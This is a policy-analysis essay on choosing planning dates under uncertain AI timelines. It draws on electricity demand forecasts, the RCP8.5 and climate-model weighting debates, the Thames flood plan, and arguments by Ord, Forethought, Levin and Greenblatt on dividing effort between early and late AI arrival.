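Opportunity cost is a good objection to careless use of the rule, because people often count only direct spending in *b*. Suppose an agency spends $1 million for each year that its safeguards are ready early, and the staff who maintain them could otherwise have produced $2 million worth of faster benefit payments. Then *b* should be $3 million, not $1 million. If lateness costs $9 million, the ratio falls from nine to three and the best quantile rises from 10% to 25%. On the invented timeline, the date moves from the end of 2031 to the end of 2034, which is still seven years before the median.

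The objection about premature rules is stronger, since a bad rule may keep doing harm after AI arrives. A licensing system that protects large companies from competition could last for decades, because those companies would lobby to keep it. Such a rule has a one-off cost as well as a yearly one, and the simple formula omits the one-off cost. A government can reduce the problem by building its ability to make rules before it imposes them. It can hire testers, obtain access to unreleased models and draft legislation early, when *b* is fairly small, and bring the binding restrictions into force later, provided that it can do so quickly. If passing a law takes three years, the government has to begin that part early too.

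Sarma and colleagues warn that the argument from unequal costs can justify almost any level of precautionary spending. As *a* grows, *b* / (*a* + *b*) approaches zero, so the best date moves towards the present however unlikely early arrival is. Someone who puts the loss at $1,000 trillion can defend spending up to $1 billion to prevent a one-in-a-million chance of it. An opponent can argue the same way by claiming that a premature rule would prevent a cure for ageing, and the answer then depends only on which side claims the larger loss.

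Part of the remedy is to count the harm a measure would prevent, rather than all the harm that is possible. If a catastrophe has probability *p* and would cause harm *K*, a measure that reduces its probability by a fraction *r* is worth at most *p* · *r* · *K*. A monitoring office that would notice the danger but could do nothing about it has an *r* of zero, so it is worth nothing for this purpose, however large *K* is. Defenders of a measure should have to explain where their value of *r* comes from. With a limited budget, the agency can also rank its options by the harm each prevents per dollar. An enormous *K* then raises the value of every measure against the same catastrophe but doesn't change their ranking relative to each other.

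A planner can also run the rule backwards. Instead of assuming a cost ratio, ask what ratio would justify the proposed date:

*a* / *b* = (1 − *F(t)*) / *F(t)*.

Suppose someone proposes having safeguards ready by the end of 2027. On the invented timeline, which gives a 2% chance of arrival by then, this makes sense only if being late is at least 49 times as bad as being early. Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast put the chance at about 10%, which lowers the required ratio to nine. By November, Lifland and colleagues put it at 35–65%. At 35%, being late has to be about 1.9 times as bad as being early. At 65%, the date is right even if being early is somewhat worse. Officials can then discuss whether a ratio of 49 or two is believable without having to put a figure on the harm from a catastrophe.

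Very high ratios have another weakness. A ratio of 99 to one calls for the 1% quantile, which AI Impacts doesn't ask researchers for. That date comes mostly from the curve the analyst fitted, so a different curve can move it by years even if the researchers' answers stay the same. An agency that needs the 1% quantile should ask experts for it directly and have them describe how AI could arrive that soon.

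Planning for a low quantile also doesn't require believing that AI will arrive early. In January 2026, when Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians were still years away, the AI Futures Project wrote that it could not confidently predict a year but that the world should prepare for AGI soon. Ord similarly distinguishes hedging against early arrival, which he recommends to governments, from betting on it. A plan that is ready by the 10% date is a hedge rather than a bet as long as it has enough resources left to work even if AI takes another 20 years.

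### One organisation, several quantiles

The official's agency has several decisions to make, and the costs of error differ between them. The ratios here are invented, and for simplicity all three decisions use the same milestone and the invented timeline:

| Decision | Late compared with early | Quantile | Date to be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect claimants' records from attacks by AI | 9 to 1 | 10% | End of 2031 |
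| Retrain caseworkers for other jobs | Equal | 50% | End of 2041 |
| Give up half of the office space | 1 to 4 | 80% | End of 2051 |

If the agency protects the records too early, it pays for some extra security, but if it protects them too late, criminals may publish the medical histories of thousands of people. Retraining caseworkers too early leaves claimants waiting, and retraining them too late leaves staff without useful work, so these two errors may be about equally bad. If the agency gives up its offices too early, it has to rent new ones at short notice, while keeping them too long only wastes rent.

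The decisions also depend on different milestones. Attackers can use a new capability as soon as they get hold of it, but caseworkers' jobs depend on how quickly organisations adopt AI. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will exist by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. He gives a 25% chance that AI will be doing half of those jobs within three years of that point and a 50% chance that it will take less than ten years. If the two forecasts are treated as independent, interpolating between his figures gives a 25% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge work by about 2038. If being late is three times as bad as being early, an agency using his forecasts should have its security ready by 2027 but has about 11 more years to prepare for the change in jobs.

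That seems to support RAND's advice to let economic policy follow observed effects, but Sarma and colleagues add an exception. Unemployment insurance, retraining programmes and benefits that people can take from job to job need years of legislation and administrative work, so governments have to build them before the job losses appear. They also doubt that retraining would help much if AI suddenly took over a wide range of office work, because comparable new jobs might not appear. Alexander gives a one-in-four chance of a gap under three years, so a government that waits until AI can do the work and then needs four years to pass a law and set up payments has at least a one-in-four chance of being late. It can sensibly set up the payment system in time for the fast end and wait until people start losing jobs to decide whether to spend money on it.

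Teams can plan around different quantiles and still be consistent, as long as they use the same probabilities for the same milestone and differ only in their costs. A finance ministry that suspects inconsistency because one team is planning for 2031 and another for 2041 can ask each team for the chance that AI reaches the milestone by the end of 2036. On the invented timeline, they should all answer 35%. If the security team says 80% and the property team says 5%, they have changed the forecast to suit their plans.

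## High and central cases in electricity and climate planning

Electricity planners must decide how much power to provide for data centres, and climate planners must decide how much warming and sea-level rise to prepare for. Both have had to choose between high and central cases, and some of their choices can now be compared with what happened.

### Electricity for data centres

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises on energy policy, published a set of cases for data centres in April 2025. According to IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity. In the Base Case they use about 945 TWh in 2030. For 2035, the IEA added three alternatives:

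| Case | Main assumption | Use in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | People adopt AI faster, and companies can build data centres more quickly | Over 1,700 TWh |
| Base | Current industry projections, with some supply limits | About 1,200 TWh |
| High Efficiency | As much AI as in the Base Case, with less electricity per task | About 970 TWh |
| Headwinds | People adopt AI more slowly, and local bottlenecks delay building | About 700 TWh |

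The two lower cases have very different implications for anyone planning around AI itself. People use as much AI in the High Efficiency case as in the Base Case, so an agency that took a low electricity forecast as a sign of slow AI adoption could be badly wrong.

The central case has held up well so far. Data centre electricity demand grew by 17% in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, compared with 15% a year in the Base Case. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the IEA projected demand of 1,000 TWh by 2030. That is only 6% above the earlier figure. Over the same 19 months, Kokotajlo's median date for expert-level AI moved by years in both directions.

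Electricity forecasts are steadier partly because physical shortages limit how fast demand can grow. The IEA expects shortages of chip packaging, memory chips and power equipment to last for years, and lowered its projection to account for them. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* explains that these bottlenecks make the more aggressive near-term cases less likely, but that investment in removing them could allow even higher demand after 2030. Planners therefore need to specify a year when they ask for a high case.

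### Requests that may never become buildings

A grid company also knows how much power developers have asked for, but the total can be implausibly high. IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* reports that 140 proposed British data centres could need 50 gigawatts (GW), 5 GW more than the country's peak demand. If they ran at full power all year, they would use about 438 TWh, more than all the world's data centres used in 2024. Planned capacity in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland also far exceeds the peak demand their grids can support, and the IEA expects developers to abandon some of it.

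Developers often request connections in several places for one project, because a place in the queue costs little compared with having no power. Grid planners therefore discount the requests. If project *i* asks for *sᵢ* gigawatts, has a probability *pᵢ* of being built and would draw a share *uᵢ* of the power it asked for, the expected demand is

Σ *sᵢ* · *pᵢ* · *uᵢ*.

In this invented example, every completed data centre draws half of what its developer requested:

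| Stage | Requested | Chance of completion | Expected demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under construction | 2 GW | 95% | 0.95 GW |
| Signed contract and deposit | 4 GW | 60% | 1.2 GW |
| Application only | 20 GW | 10% | 1 GW |
| Total | 26 GW | | 3.15 GW |

Planners can estimate these discounts from earlier projects. In 2025 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, assumed that new data centres would start six months late and draw about half the power they had requested, because earlier ones had drawn roughly that share. It is harder to estimate the chance that a project still at the application stage will be completed. If that chance were 30% instead of 10%, the total in the example would rise by nearly two thirds. The projects also depend on the same investors' enthusiasm for AI, so many of them could go ahead or collapse together, and the actual total may be far from the expected one.

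When a utility's demand forecast proves too high, its customers usually pay for the unneeded equipment, because the utility recovers the cost of lines and substations through their bills over decades. If a utility with two million customers spends $900 million on equipment for data centres that never open, those customers pay an average of $450 each, plus interest.

Regulators can move this cost to the developers. In July 2025 Ohio's regulator ordered new large data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the power they sign up for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Requests then fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. Some of the missing projects may have moved to other states, but many were probably speculative.

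A company can build a data centre in two to three years, but the power lines and plants it needs usually take longer. If a forecast is too low and the grid company starts late, new customers have to wait, move elsewhere or run their own generators, and scarce power can raise prices for everyone. More than 2,500 GW of projects were waiting for connections worldwide in February 2026, according to WAM's *IEA* (2026), though that figure includes wind farms, solar farms and batteries as well as data centres.

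Under the cost-ratio rule, the grid company should build closer to the high case if a shortage would do more harm than a surplus. But the ratio differs between the people affected. A data centre owner loses a lot from a shortage and, under ordinary tariffs, little from a surplus, while a household may pay for the surplus for decades. Ohio's rule shifts some of the cost of a surplus from households to developers. It also improves the forecast, because developers now have a reason to ask only for what they expect to use.

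### How a worst case became "business as usual"

Climate scientists took much longer to sort out what their high case meant. Around 2010, they chose four emissions pathways that would produce clearly different amounts of warming when run through their models. The highest was RCP8.5, where RCP stands for "representative concentration pathway" and 8.5 is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre. *RCP 8.5* (Riahi, Rao and colleagues, 2011) describes a world with no climate policy, a large population, slow income growth and modest improvements in technology.

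RCP8.5 was around the 90th percentile of published no-policy scenarios. It was also the only one of the four pathways without climate policy, so people used it to show what would happen if governments did nothing. Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario*, found that hundreds of papers called it "business as usual". RCP8.5's developers had called it "a high-emission business as usual scenario", meaning that it was at the high end of such scenarios. Keywan Riahi, one of the developers, later regretted not making this clearer.

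A fuller set of scenarios would have shown how much emissions could vary without climate policy. Researchers planned to finish one around 2012 but didn't publish it until 2017, when the label was already established.

The "90th percentile" here means that about 90% of the published no-policy scenarios had lower emissions. It can't be read as a probability, because researchers didn't write those scenarios as a random sample of possible futures. Experts' direct estimates of the probability varied widely. In one survey, energy experts gave RCP8.5 a 5% chance among no-policy futures, while a study co-written by the economist William Nordhaus estimated a 35% chance of exceeding it by 2100.

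In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for RCP8.5. In the best-known criticism, published in *Nature* in 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued that people should stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. They said it was becoming less plausible each year as clean energy got cheaper and coal use levelled off.

Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) defended RCP8.5 in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They found that total historical emissions were within 1% of the pathway and that it was the best match up to mid-century. This is weak support for its later decades, because the pathways start from the same history and take years to separate. A scenario can match today's total and still be far too high for 2100. Two milder scenarios from the newer set also match near-term emissions much better than that set's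 version of RCP8.5.

Others thought the label mattered less than the risk. Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop "business as usual" but doubted that this would change much. RealClimate (2026), a blog by climate scientists, argues that lower emissions could still cause similar damage if the climate is more sensitive than expected or if warming releases more carbon from soils and oceans. That possibility is a good reason to study extreme warming, even though it doesn't make extreme emissions likely. In 2022 the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, similarly concluded that extreme-emissions scenarios help people explore high-end risks but are not typical business-as-usual projections, according to the University of Hamburg's *RCP-8.5*.

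In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (April 2026), Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues replaced the old high pathway, calling its emissions "implausible". Their new High scenario has emissions "as high as plausible", and their Medium scenario continues the policies of 2025. They give no probabilities, because calculating them would require subjective judgements that researchers disagree on. They also warn against treating Medium as the most likely future, though its name suggests that it is.

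The old label did lasting harm in two ways. First, it exaggerated how much progress the world had made. Expected warming under current policies is about 1.7°C lower than under RCP8.5, but *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026) attributes only about 0.7°C of this to better policy and technology. The rest of the difference arises because RCP8.5 was never the likely baseline. Second, the label made climate projections easier for opponents to attack. When the new scenarios came out, President Trump wrote that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. *AI 2027* met a similar reaction when the year in its title turned out to be earlier than its developers' median forecasts.

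Lower emissions scenarios did not remove the need to plan for high warming. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, estimates these results for 2100:

| Scenario | Median warming | 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 2.9°C | 2.2–3.9°C |
| High | 3.3°C | 2.6–4.4°C |

The medians of the Medium and High scenarios are only 0.4°C apart, while the Medium range is 1.7°C wide. A city that used the High median as its worst case would be unprepared for some outcomes of the Medium scenario. The Dutch environmental agency's *New Global Climate Scenarios* (2026) advises planners in the Netherlands to keep using the existing national scenarios, including the upper bound.

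### Models that ran too hot

Climate models disagree about how much warming a given path of emissions will cause. The IPCC used to average dozens of them with equal weight, an approach researchers call "model democracy". This worked reasonably well as long as the models' spread roughly matched other evidence.

That match did not hold for the models that came out before the IPCC's 2021 report. *Climate sensitivity* is the eventual warming if carbon dioxide in the air doubles. According to Carbon Brief's *Guest post* (2022), it was above 5°C in 18% of the new models. A review of observed warming, ancient climates and physical processes gave a 90% range of 2.2–4.9°C. Some of the hottest models also reproduced past temperatures poorly.

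The IPCC responded by changing how it combined the models. It averaged the ranges from three studies that weighted models by how well they matched observed warming. It then averaged the result with the range from an *emulator*, a simple climate model tuned to the best evidence on climate sensitivity. The resulting estimates of warming by 2100 were 0.2–0.7°C lower than the plain average of the models, depending on the emissions scenario.

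The IPCC published these adjusted figures only for global temperature and sea level, so researchers studying local floods or heatwaves still had to use the original models. As a shortcut, Hausfather, Marvel and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Climate simulations* that researchers keep only the models that warm by 1.4–2.2°C by the time carbon dioxide, rising 1% a year, has doubled. This drops about 40% of the models but closely reproduces the IPCC's global result. Researchers would still use the hot models to study unlikely disasters, because the chance of a climate sensitivity above 5°C is more than 5%.

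Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues (2022) argued against the screening within months, in *Climate impact assessments should not discount ‘hot’ models*. More recent evidence has counted against some of the coolest models. Myhre, Hodnebrog and Loeb (2025), in *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint*, showed that low-sensitivity models fail to reproduce the growing gap between the energy Earth absorbs and the energy it gives off. In August 2026, Aris reported in *The world is on track to warm 25% more* that new research had found the discarded hot models more accurate. If other scientists confirm this, the IPCC will have to revise its weights. It could do so without rerunning the models, because the hot models' results are still available.

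Researchers can avoid part of the dispute by studying the effects of a given level of warming, such as 2°C, regardless of when each model reaches it. A hot model reaches 2°C earlier, but its projection of rainfall at that level may be as good as any other model's. This approach works for most effects, though some also depend on how fast the warming happens. Planners still need a separate estimate of when the world will reach 2°C.

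### The Thames Estuary

The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, used both a central and an extreme case in its 2012 Thames Estuary 2100 plan to protect London and the land downstream of it from tidal floods. The agency based its schedule of works on a sea level rise of about 90 centimetres by 2100. It also tested the plan against an extreme case in which the highest tides rise by 2.7 metres.

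The planners used the central case to decide when to repair walls, raise them, and replace or upgrade the Thames Barrier, the movable gates that close against high tides. Under the original schedule, the government would choose a long-term solution around 2050 and have it working by 2070. With the extreme case, the planners could check whether each early step would still let London switch to something larger, such as a new barrier further downstream. They could then ask councils to keep the necessary riverside land free, which costs far less than building a barrier that London may not need.

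An extreme case can also show when a schedule is too slow. If the water rose steadily from 2010 and was 2.7 metres higher by 2100, it would pass 90 centimetres around 2040. London would then need a new barrier long before 2070, and planning and building one takes decades. The agency therefore measures the sea level and other conditions and reviews the plan regularly. In its 2023 update, it brought the decision on the barrier forward to 2040 and the deadline for raising defences upstream of it from 2065 to 2050.

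Before the plan came out, Met Office research led the planners to lower their extreme case from 4.2 metres to 2.7. At the lower figure, a permanent dam across the estuary was unlikely to be necessary this century. If they had designed everything for the original figure, they might have committed London to building this very expensive structure.

### What carries over to AI

The official's agency can use its central and high cases for different purposes, as the Thames plan does. It could schedule most retraining by the central forecast, then check whether each contract and lease would still make sense if AI matched experts by 2028. A ten-year software contract with no exit clause might fail that test, even if the agency thinks AI is unlikely to match experts that soon. Like the Thames planners, the agency should state what each case is for. Otherwise people can mistake a stress test for a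 forecast, as they did with RCP8.5.

Just as climate planners can ask what happens at each level of warming, an agency can ask what happens at each level of AI capability. Experts who disagree by 20 years about when AI will complete month-long tasks may still agree on how such AI would affect a benefits office. The agency can study those effects once and combine them with any timeline. Uncertainty about the climate's response is wider than the gap between the Medium and High medians, so the agency should expect disagreement about AI's effects to matter too.

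Suppliers' promises resemble requests for grid connections. If ten companies offer the agency an automated claims system by 2029, the agency can estimate how many will deliver on time from how often similar projects have done so. It can also demand compensation for late delivery, which should discourage companies from promising dates they don't expect to meet.

The IPCC's way of weighting models works much less well for AI forecasts. Climate models use the same well-tested physics, and scientists can check them against more than a century of temperature measurements and evidence from the last ice age. Nobody has a comparable record for HLMI, and forecasters don't share a theory of how AI will reach it. An analyst who drops the boldest AI forecasters because they are far from the average is just assuming the average is right. Climate scientists based their screening on outside evidence, and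 newer evidence may still reverse it. An analyst can still reject an AI model that fails to reproduce recent progress, but passing that test is only weak evidence that the model's date for HLMI is right.

AI also changes much faster than sea level does. The Thames planners could bring a decision forward by ten years and still have 17 years to make it. The length of the software tasks AI could complete grew about sixfold in the four months to February 2026. If an agency reviews its plan every five years and then needs three more to act, AI could pass several of its planning levels before the agency responds.

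## Spreading effort across early and late arrival

The cost-ratio rule gives an agency one date by which a particular safeguard should be ready. A ministry, charity or research funder with dozens of projects also has to decide how to split its effort between preparing for AI that arrives in the next few years and preparing for AI that arrives in the 2030s or later. The people who have thought most about this want to prevent an AI catastrophe, so most of their examples come from AI safety research and policy careers, but other planners can use the same arithmetic.

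### Probability times leverage

*Leverage* is how much good a given effort does if a particular timeline turns out to be the true one. A planner who keeps the whole distribution can divide it into periods and give each the weight

*wᵢ* = *pᵢ* · *lᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the chance that AI arrives in period *i* and *lᵢ* is the good that the next unit of effort does if it arrives then. In this invented example, a ministry currently spends equal amounts on preparing for three periods:

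| Arrival | Chance | Harm the next $1 million prevents if AI arrives then | Expected harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | 20% | $12 million | $2.4 million |
| 2031–2036 | 50% | $3 million | $1.5 million |
| 2037 or later | 30% | $3 million | $0.9 million |

AI is most likely to arrive in the middle period, but the ministry does the most good by spending its next $1 million on preparing for early arrival.

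The ministry shouldn't move its whole budget there, because the best projects usually get money first and leverage falls as spending rises. If doubling a period's spending halves its leverage, the best split of the budget is proportional to the figures in the last column, which gives shares of 50%, 31% and 19%. With that split, another $1 million prevents $1.6 million of expected harm in any of the three periods.

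Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gives a reason to expect leverage to fall in this way. If nobody knows how hard a problem is, even to within a factor of a thousand, each doubling of the work on it adds about the same chance of solving it. The value of a little extra work is then

*v* = *p* · *n* / *r*,

where *p* is the chance of facing the problem, *n* is how relevant today's work will be, and *r* is all the work that people will do on it before they need the answer.

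Cotton-Barratt compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in 20 to 70 years, using estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their median estimates were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival and that work on it was 1.5 times as relevant, but that late arrival would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these three figures gives 3.3, so by these estimates extra work on early arrival was worth about three times as much as extra work on late arrival. The individual answers varied so widely that using the lowest answer to each question gives 0.12, while using the highest gives about 150.

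The median result also reverses if today's work mainly attracts more work later. In a second model, effort on each problem grows exponentially, so someone who adds 1% to the work done so far also adds 1% to all later totals. Extra work is then more valuable where people have done less already, and the median answers give 0.66, which makes work on late arrival about 1.5 times as valuable as work on early arrival. Cotton-Barratt thought reality was somewhere between the two models. The early period in that comparison ends in 2035, and many forecasters now consider arrival by then likely, so the inputs are out of date, though the formulas still work.

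### Why early arrival may have more leverage

The people preparing for AI today will have done a large share of all the preparation if it arrives in 2028, but a smaller share if it arrives in 2040, because governments, companies and many more researchers will have had time to join in. Delaney adds in *What timelines to act on* that most of the world doesn't take a near-term leap in AI seriously, which gives outsized influence to those who do. Early arrival may also be more dangerous, as the section on the fast end showed.

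The near future is also easier to predict. Someone preparing for 2028 can name the likely companies, the training methods and most of the politicians involved, but would have to guess at these for 2040.

Work on late arrival can also often wait. Suppose an office has 60 staff, and AI will arrive at the end of either 2031 or 2036, with equal chances. If half the staff work on each date from the start, the early date gets 150 person-years of work. If AI doesn't arrive in 2031, everyone turns to the later date, which gets 450 in total. To give the two dates equal effort, all 60 would have to spend the first five years on the early date.

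This argument is weaker for work whose benefits build up over time. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) estimated that specific research done decades ahead could be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, because people can't yet see which problems will matter. But recruiting people, training them or correcting a field's direction could be worth ten times as much if done early. A funder preparing for 2040 can postpone much of the technical research but not the training of the people who will do it.

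### Forethought's comparison of 2027, 2035 and 2045

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (Mia Taylor and William MacAskill, Forethought, January 2026) is a rough note comparing three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. In the 2027 case, one of today's leading American companies is very probably the first to do this, AI then improves very fast, and governments have prepared little. By 2035, governments and businesses have had a decade to get used to today's AI, and China has a substantial chance of leading. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, and AI probably improves more slowly after automation than in the earlier cases.

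Taylor and MacAskill accept that early arrival is more neglected and brings a higher risk that AI seizes control from humanity (*takeover*). But later arrival gives people more time to build up money, staff and knowledge. Taylor and MacAskill estimate that the effective altruism community, which supports much of this work, has grown by 10–25% a year. Eight more years at those rates would multiply its resources by two to six.

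They also argue that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows is likely to be good. The value of such work is therefore

(reduction in takeover risk) · (value of the future without a takeover).

To estimate the second factor, each of them judged the chance that humanity would get past four further obstacles. Taylor's estimate comes first in each cell and MacAskill's second, with the percentages rounded:

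| Chance of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding rule by fewer than 20 people | 76%, 80% | 80%, 87% | 75%, 80% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97%, 99% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 96% |
| Power going to people with good enough values | 57%, 16% | 65%, 20% | 55%, 14% |
| Those people then reasoning and bargaining well | 50%, 35% | 55%, 42% | 40%, 40% |
| Published product | 0.21, 0.044 | 0.27, 0.068 | 0.14, 0.043 |

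(Taylor's four figures for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, but this doesn't change the order.)

Taylor is far more optimistic than MacAskill about people's values, but both rate the 2035 case highest. The 2027 case rates lower mainly because very fast progress could let a small group seize power. The 2045 case rates lower mainly because authoritarian governments, especially China's, would probably have more influence. The 2035 future is worth 29% more than the 2027 one by Taylor's figures and 54% more by MacAskill's. If the two cases are equally likely, someone who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case should therefore prefer the 2027 case only if they could reduce the risk there by about 1.3 to 1.5 points.

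Taylor and MacAskill think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well pass that test. Funders probably don't, because new projects can't usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars in a year or two. With slower progress, funders might also be able to pay for research by large numbers of AI systems that people can still control. For work that would improve the future if there is no AI takeover, such as preventing coups, they tentatively favour planning for dates like 2045, because they think humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover if AI arrives late.

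They have little confidence in the numbers and say they could have ranked 2027 first on a different day. The comparison also deliberately leaves out how likely each date is. A funder who now gives 50% to the 2027 case and 25% to the 2035 case should favour 2035 only if leverage in that case is more than twice as high. Since January, Lifland and colleagues have come to think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, which favours the early case. But the time left to prepare for it has fallen from 23 months to 13, so a new project could achieve less.

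### Hedging and long projects

Ord recommends hedging by giving early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify. In *Broad Timelines*, he worries that people already working on AI risk may have gone further and bet on early arrival, though he isn't sure, because it is hard to see everything they are working on.

In early 2026, Kokotajlo put 28% on AI arriving in the current presidential term, 35% in the next, and then 13% and 24% later. Someone who planned only for the next term, because it was the most likely, would have ignored 65% of the probability. They would have had no protection if AI came sooner and would have missed projects that need more time.

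Ord's main example of such a project is a book. Planning, writing and publishing one, then waiting for it to influence people, takes about five years. After publishing *The Precipice*, his book on threats to humanity's survival, he thought it was too late to write another, which he now considers a mistake. He gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so a new book would keep about 80% of the value it would have with no deadline.

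A project that takes *n* years to pay off keeps 1 − *F(n)* of its value, where *F(n)* is the chance that AI arrives first. On Ord's forecast, a five-year project is worth choosing if it would do more than 1.25 times as much good as the best quick one. On Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast, which gave about an even chance of arrival within five years, it would have to do about twice as much. People's best option is often several times better than their second best, so some long projects are worth choosing even on Kokotajlo's forecast. Ord guesses that a person whose best option takes five to ten years should stick with it about half the time. He favors quick projects more than the risk of finishing late would justify on its own, because AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later.

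Some long projects also grow. In 2009, Ord and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate much of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Very little of that growth would have fallen within a three-year plan. Ord told Wiblin that governments should likewise start building institutions and negotiating treaties that may take many years.

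A planner who takes late arrival seriously should choose projects that don't depend on today's companies and politicians. As Ord points out, large language models didn't exist nine years before he wrote, and the next nine years could change AI just as much.

### Whether to take a master's degree

In *Timelines to what?*, Levin (2026) works through a simplified career choice. Someone can start a policy job in January 2027 or first spend two years on a master's degree. The degree would make them 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036 and make no difference after that.

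With a median arrival date at the end of 2033, the two options are equally valuable. Starting now gives seven years of work before transformative AI, while taking the degree gives five years worth 1.4 times as much, equivalent to seven. Levin then replaces the median with a full distribution, so that work after 2033 also counts, and the degree becomes slightly more valuable.

Levin also objects to treating the arrival of AI as a deadline. People have probably already made some of the decisions that will shape AI's effects. They will make others around the time AI becomes able to threaten human survival, and others afterwards, when they choose how to use it. Levin therefore proposes forecasting when people will make the important decisions.

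The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt roughly estimated that 15% of the importance falls before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. Greenblatt gave an even chance that AI research would be fully automated by March 2031, yet put 60% of the importance after 2032. With these figures, starting now covers 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 points of importance, and taking the degree covers 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63.

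Levin's last step is to adjust for leverage. He assumes that work does three times as much good before 2029 as in 2029–2036, and a third as much after 2036. Multiplying Greenblatt's figures by these numbers and rescaling them to 100% gives 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%. Levin calls the result a DIAL distribution, for "decision importance, adjusted for leverage". It reverses the answer:

| Method | Start work now | Take the degree first |
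|---|---|---|
| Years before the median date | 7 | 7 |
| Importance of decisions | 60 | 63 |
| Importance adjusted for leverage | 87 | 60 |

The leverage figures are very rough. Levin adapted them from a 2024 survey inside Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, that had asked a slightly different question, and says they may be totally wrong. But the conclusion doesn't need a multiplier as high as three. If leverage before 2029 is *m* times its level in 2029–2036, starting now is better when

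15*m* + 45 > 63,

which is true for any *m* above 1.2. The multiplier for the years after 2036 has no effect, because by then the degree no longer matters. With Levin's multiplier of three, the degree would have to double the person's effectiveness to be worth taking.

The official could make a similar forecast for the agency. If the agency is due to sign a ten-year software contract in 2028, that may be its most important decision about AI, even if AI can't do the caseworkers' jobs until 2036.

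### Greenblatt's reply

Greenblatt agreed with much of *Broad Timelines* but replied that most people should still focus on early arrival. One reason is that Greenblatt considers early arrival more likely than Ord does, giving about a 25% chance of full automation of AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five. Greenblatt also thinks effort has more leverage if arrival is early, partly because people work better on problems that feel immediate and concrete.

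Greenblatt's other reason is the argument about transfer mentioned earlier, that work for short timelines is usually more useful on long ones than the reverse. Suppose a project aimed at early arrival keeps 60% of its value if AI comes late, and one aimed at late arrival keeps 10% if AI comes early. If *p* is the chance of early arrival and the projects are otherwise equally good, their values are

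early project: *p* + 0.6 · (1 − *p*)

late project: (1 − *p*) + 0.1 · *p*.

The early project is better whenever *p* is above about 31%, even though late arrival may be more than twice as likely.

However, it is easy to overestimate how useful work aimed at early arrival will be if AI arrives late. A safety test for today's models may be useless for models built very differently. One critic replied to Greenblatt that AI companies have used short timelines to justify building more powerful AI themselves, which could do harm however long AI takes to arrive. Forethought accepts that research aimed at early arrival trains people who can later turn to other problems, but points out that postponing work for late arrival sometimes has a downside. The objection Greenblatt takes most seriously is that work to make the future better, as opposed to preventing a takeover, may deserve a large share of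 the effort and have more leverage if AI arrives late.

Greenblatt has also argued that moderate shifts in the median, such as from six years away to 15, don't make a big difference to deciding what to do. In his view, raising the chance of full automation within three years from 20% to 50% might call for a large change in strategy.

The same is true of the ministry's budget. Swapping the chances of arrival in the middle and late periods moves the median from 2034 to the end of 2036, but early arrival should still get 50% of the budget. If the chance of early arrival instead rises from 20% to 50%, and the other two chances shrink in proportion, early arrival's share of the budget rises to 80%. The median would matter more if leverage differed greatly between the middle and late periods.

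### One person and a whole field

A field with thousands of workers can prepare for every period at once, but one person usually has to choose one, and the best choice depends on what everyone else is doing. Suppose a research field has the same ideal shares as the ministry (50% early, 31% middle and 19% late) but currently puts 80% of its effort into early arrival, 15% into the middle period and 5% into late arrival. Under the same assumption about falling leverage, the next person to join would do six times as much good by working on late arrival as on early arrival, although the field as a whole should still put half its effort into early arrival.

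People who agree on the ideal shares can therefore give newcomers opposite advice if they disagree about what the field is doing now. Ord suspects that the field neglects projects that take five years or more, while Levin isn't sure that its current allocation is far from the leverage-adjusted one. A survey of what people in the field work on could settle more of this disagreement than another timeline forecast.

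People with the same forecast can also choose differently because they differ in what they can do. An engineer at a leading AI company can influence a system that comes out next year, but a 17-year-old probably can't influence anything important about AI in 2027 and may do more good by studying.

A funder large enough to shape the whole field has to decide how fast to spend as well. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, model one funder who controls all the money for reducing AI risk and wants to maximise

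Σ P(AGI arrives in year *t*) · P(success, given the preparation done by year *t*).

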